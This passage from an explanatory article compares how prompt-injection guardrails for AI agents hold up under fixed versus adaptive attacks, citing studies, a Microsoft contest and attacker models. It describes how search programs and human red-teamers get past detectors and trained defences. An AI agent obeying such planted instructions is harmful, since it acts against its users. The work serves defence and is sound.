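| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 4% | 82% | 70 |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 13 | 0% | 84% | 77 |

Meta SecAlign looks seven times as safe as the ordinary model under the fixed attack, but the two are almost equally safe under adaptive attack. The results for GPT-5 Mini show even more clearly that fixed tests can mislead. The standard attack never worked on this model, with or without an added defence, but the adaptive search broke it in 75% of cases without one.

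PIGuard with Meta SecAlign is the best test of layering in the table. The fixed attack never succeeded against the combination, but the search succeeded in 64% of cases, no better than with PIGuard around the ordinary model. The second layer did raise the median number of tries from 45 to 93. With the other detectors and with MELON, Meta SecAlign's training raised the median two- to sixfold. This extra effort for the attacker is worth having unless the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system.

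Putting PIGuard in front of Meta SecAlign 70B also cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the model completed from 73% to 38%. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem, because many successful attacks look harmless out of context and a detector could catch them only by flagging more legitimate text. They still recommend detectors as a limited layer of defense against unsophisticated attacks.

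Human attackers did better than the search program. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Most individual attempts failed, though. MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%, but at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

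Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks, which require access to a model's weights, unreliable. They generally recommend searching through ordinary text instead, which doesn't require the weights. The smallest open-weight model in their table has 70 billion parameters, so the rates for a 4B or 8B model could differ. A weaker model might fail to complete some attacks, as happened in the command-line tests, but that would be a poor reason to trust its guardrails.

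### A newer test on two newer models

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and current models may resist attacks better. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested two recent models, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen3.6-35B activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token and ran with reasoning off.

Damianakis and Psounis's program, AutoPI, has a language model write an attack for a particular task, observes what the agent does and tries again. One version works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an attack and refines the ones that fail. The other keeps rewriting AgentDojo's standard attack. They also ran PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, two attackers built by other researchers that practise in advance. On Qwen, they limited each attacker to the computing power the catalogue version used, counting any practice.

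| Attacker | Tries per case, Qwen | Qwen3.6-35B | Tries per case, Haiku | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 1 | 10.4% | 1 | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, catalogue | Up to 529 | 42.9% | Up to 529 | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed attack | Up to 601 | 68.2% | Up to 601 | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | Up to 32 | 57.3% | 50 to 200 | 5.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | Up to 41 | 84.1% | Up to 100 | 5.2% |

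On Qwen, the adaptive attack succeeded four to eight times as often as the fixed attack. On Haiku, the success rate rose only from 4.1% to 6.2%, a difference of two cases out of 97 that could be chance.

Haiku's result is the best evidence here that a model can resist attackers who adapt. It contrasts with the collapse of Meta SecAlign, although the two studies used different attackers and budgets. AutoPI also used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, and a stronger model might have written attacks that succeeded against Haiku more often. Haiku is not an open-weight model, and the open-weight model in the same test failed to resist the attacks.

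The variety of attacks in a developer's training data may explain part of the difference. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment that trained a model on automatically generated attacks, which clustered around two templates. The success rate of attacks from an unfamiliar family then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of cases but one restricted to a single family of techniques in only 36%. An adaptive test can therefore also overstate a model's resistance if the attacker keeps returning to the same few ideas.

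### Microsoft's competition against stacked defences

The most direct test of a full stack of guardrails had a more encouraging result. Microsoft ran a public competition, LLMail-Inject, in which participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user hadn't requested. The competition ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and let researchers develop attacks against specific defences, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), from Microsoft's security response team, MSRC.

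The defences were spotlighting, a trained detector, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which reads a model's activations. Participants attacked them one at a time and all together. An attack counted only if it reached the assistant's context, escaped detection and triggered exactly the right email. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, somewhat above the cutoff for small models.

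*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 461,640 submissions to an attack contest. In the second phase, nobody beat the full stack of guardrails on GPT-4o-mini. An undated leaderboard in the paper shows three successes against the same stack on Phi-3. Each had to get past all the layers at once, so no layer was a firm barrier for that model.

A stack of different methods around GPT-4o-mini withstood attack, whereas hundreds of people broke every scenario that used a single defence in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. This is evidence for layering defences. Attackers may have struggled to get past all the layers at once, because a text forceful enough to redirect the assistant would have been easier for the detector or the judge to notice.

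The result covers only one assistant and one kind of harmful action. The number of submissions covers every configuration, so it doesn't show how much effort attackers put into breaking the full stack. The three successes on Phi-3 are too few to measure how much the model matters, but they suggest that a stack that protects one model may not fully protect another. Someone who builds the same stack around an 8B model can't assume they will get the same result Microsoft got with GPT-4o-mini.

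### Three kinds of attacker

Who wrote the page determines whether the fixed or the adaptive rates apply. The table separates three attackers by what they know and how often they can try, and lists the guardrails with favourable evidence for each attacker.

| Attacker | Knows | Tries on the victim | Guardrails with favourable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one generic line for every reader | Nothing about the reader | One | Removing hidden text, detectors, trained models, permission checks, isolation |
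| Tunes a text on a copy of a popular open model | The model | One or a few | Permission checks, isolation |
| Targets a particular system | The model, and often the guardrails and the task | Many | Isolation and fixed plans; permission checks in a limited test; Microsoft's stack on GPT-4o-mini |

Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on public pages were generic, and results on fixed attacks are a fair guide to how well guardrails handle them. Meta SecAlign's drop from 35% to 5% is a real benefit against such instructions, and so is the removal of hidden text. Someone whose local model only summarises ordinary web pages mostly faces attacks of this kind.

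The first-try results in the AutoPI study come closest to measuring an attacker who practises on a copy of the model. PIMiner, which had practised on Qwen3.6-35B itself, broke 31.9% of the cases on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the fixed attack. Climbing the Hill had trained against other models and still broke 42.6%, so attackers may not need a copy of the exact model. An AutoPI attempt takes about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, so 601 attempts take about six minutes.

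The web author still doesn't know what software surrounds the model. To test how much this matters, Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had beaten the bare Qwen model and replayed each once, unchanged, against agents with three kinds of protection. Progent and DRIFT, which check what the agent does, let 7.7% and 2.6% of the attacks succeed again. ROPE, which enforces rules based on where data came from, let 8.3% succeed. The three defences reduced ordinary usefulness by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks were written for the same user tasks they were replayed on, so a web author who has to guess the task would probably do worse.

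This protection is weaker if attackers can download the guardrails as easily as the model. Prompt Guard 2 and the Meta SecAlign adapter are public, so an attacker can rehearse against them too. An assistant's popular default settings are just as easy to copy. An unusual combination of layers may protect its owner for a while because nobody has practised against it, but that advantage disappears once an attacker targets that system.

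Nasr and colleagues tested something close to the worst case, an attacker who targets one system. Their search program received the detectors' confidence scores after each try and used a language model to work out why attempts failed. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with information about how MELON worked. Keeping the defence secret helped somewhat, but the success rate was still unacceptably high for any assistant.

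Permission checks have done better. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE each kept the success rate of the adaptive attack in *AutoDojo* below 10%. That attack succeeded in fewer cases on the undefended Qwen model than the strongest attackers did, so a stronger attack might raise that rate. Damianakis and Psounis likewise call their own replay results a lower bound, because AutoPI could not adapt to the three defences.

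A person running a local assistant could also limit the number of tries, for example by having the program stop reading a sender's emails after a few blocked tool calls. If each try has a 0.4% chance of success, cutting the number of tries from 1,000 to five lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 98% to 2%. A limit wouldn't help against an attacker who rehearses on an identical set-up or sends each email from a new address. None of these tests measured the effect of such limits.

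### The defenders' reply

People who build systems like CaMeL reply that the whole contest over wording is avoidable. Let *x* be the text on a page and T(x) the set of tool calls that the agent makes after reading it. Tests of a detector or a trained model can show only that T(x) was harmless for the texts that somebody tried. If the agent fixes its plan before reading the page, then

T(x) ⊆ plan, for every x.

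Against CaMeL and similar designs, an attacker can't add a tool call by rewording an injection, however many times they try. Researchers who build such attacks largely accept this. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios, and Damianakis and Psounis say that rewriting an injection can't test a system whose resistance comes from its design.

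But the guarantee covers only the stated property. A fixed plan doesn't by itself stop an attacker from changing the recipient of an email or the price in a database. Similarly, nameless tokenization stops page text from becoming a control token but not from imitating one.

Nasr and colleagues also object that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They suggest testing the designs on tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. For example, an assistant told to work through an online to-do list must either refuse or base some of its actions on the page's text, and if it does so, the wording of that text matters again.

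The software also has to enforce the design correctly, and NemoClaw's exposed model server shows that it may not. Adaptive testing is still useful for finding such gaps, but the tester should attack the rules and settings as well as rewording the planted instruction.

A summariser can't have this kind of guarantee for its text, because the page is supposed to determine what the summary says.
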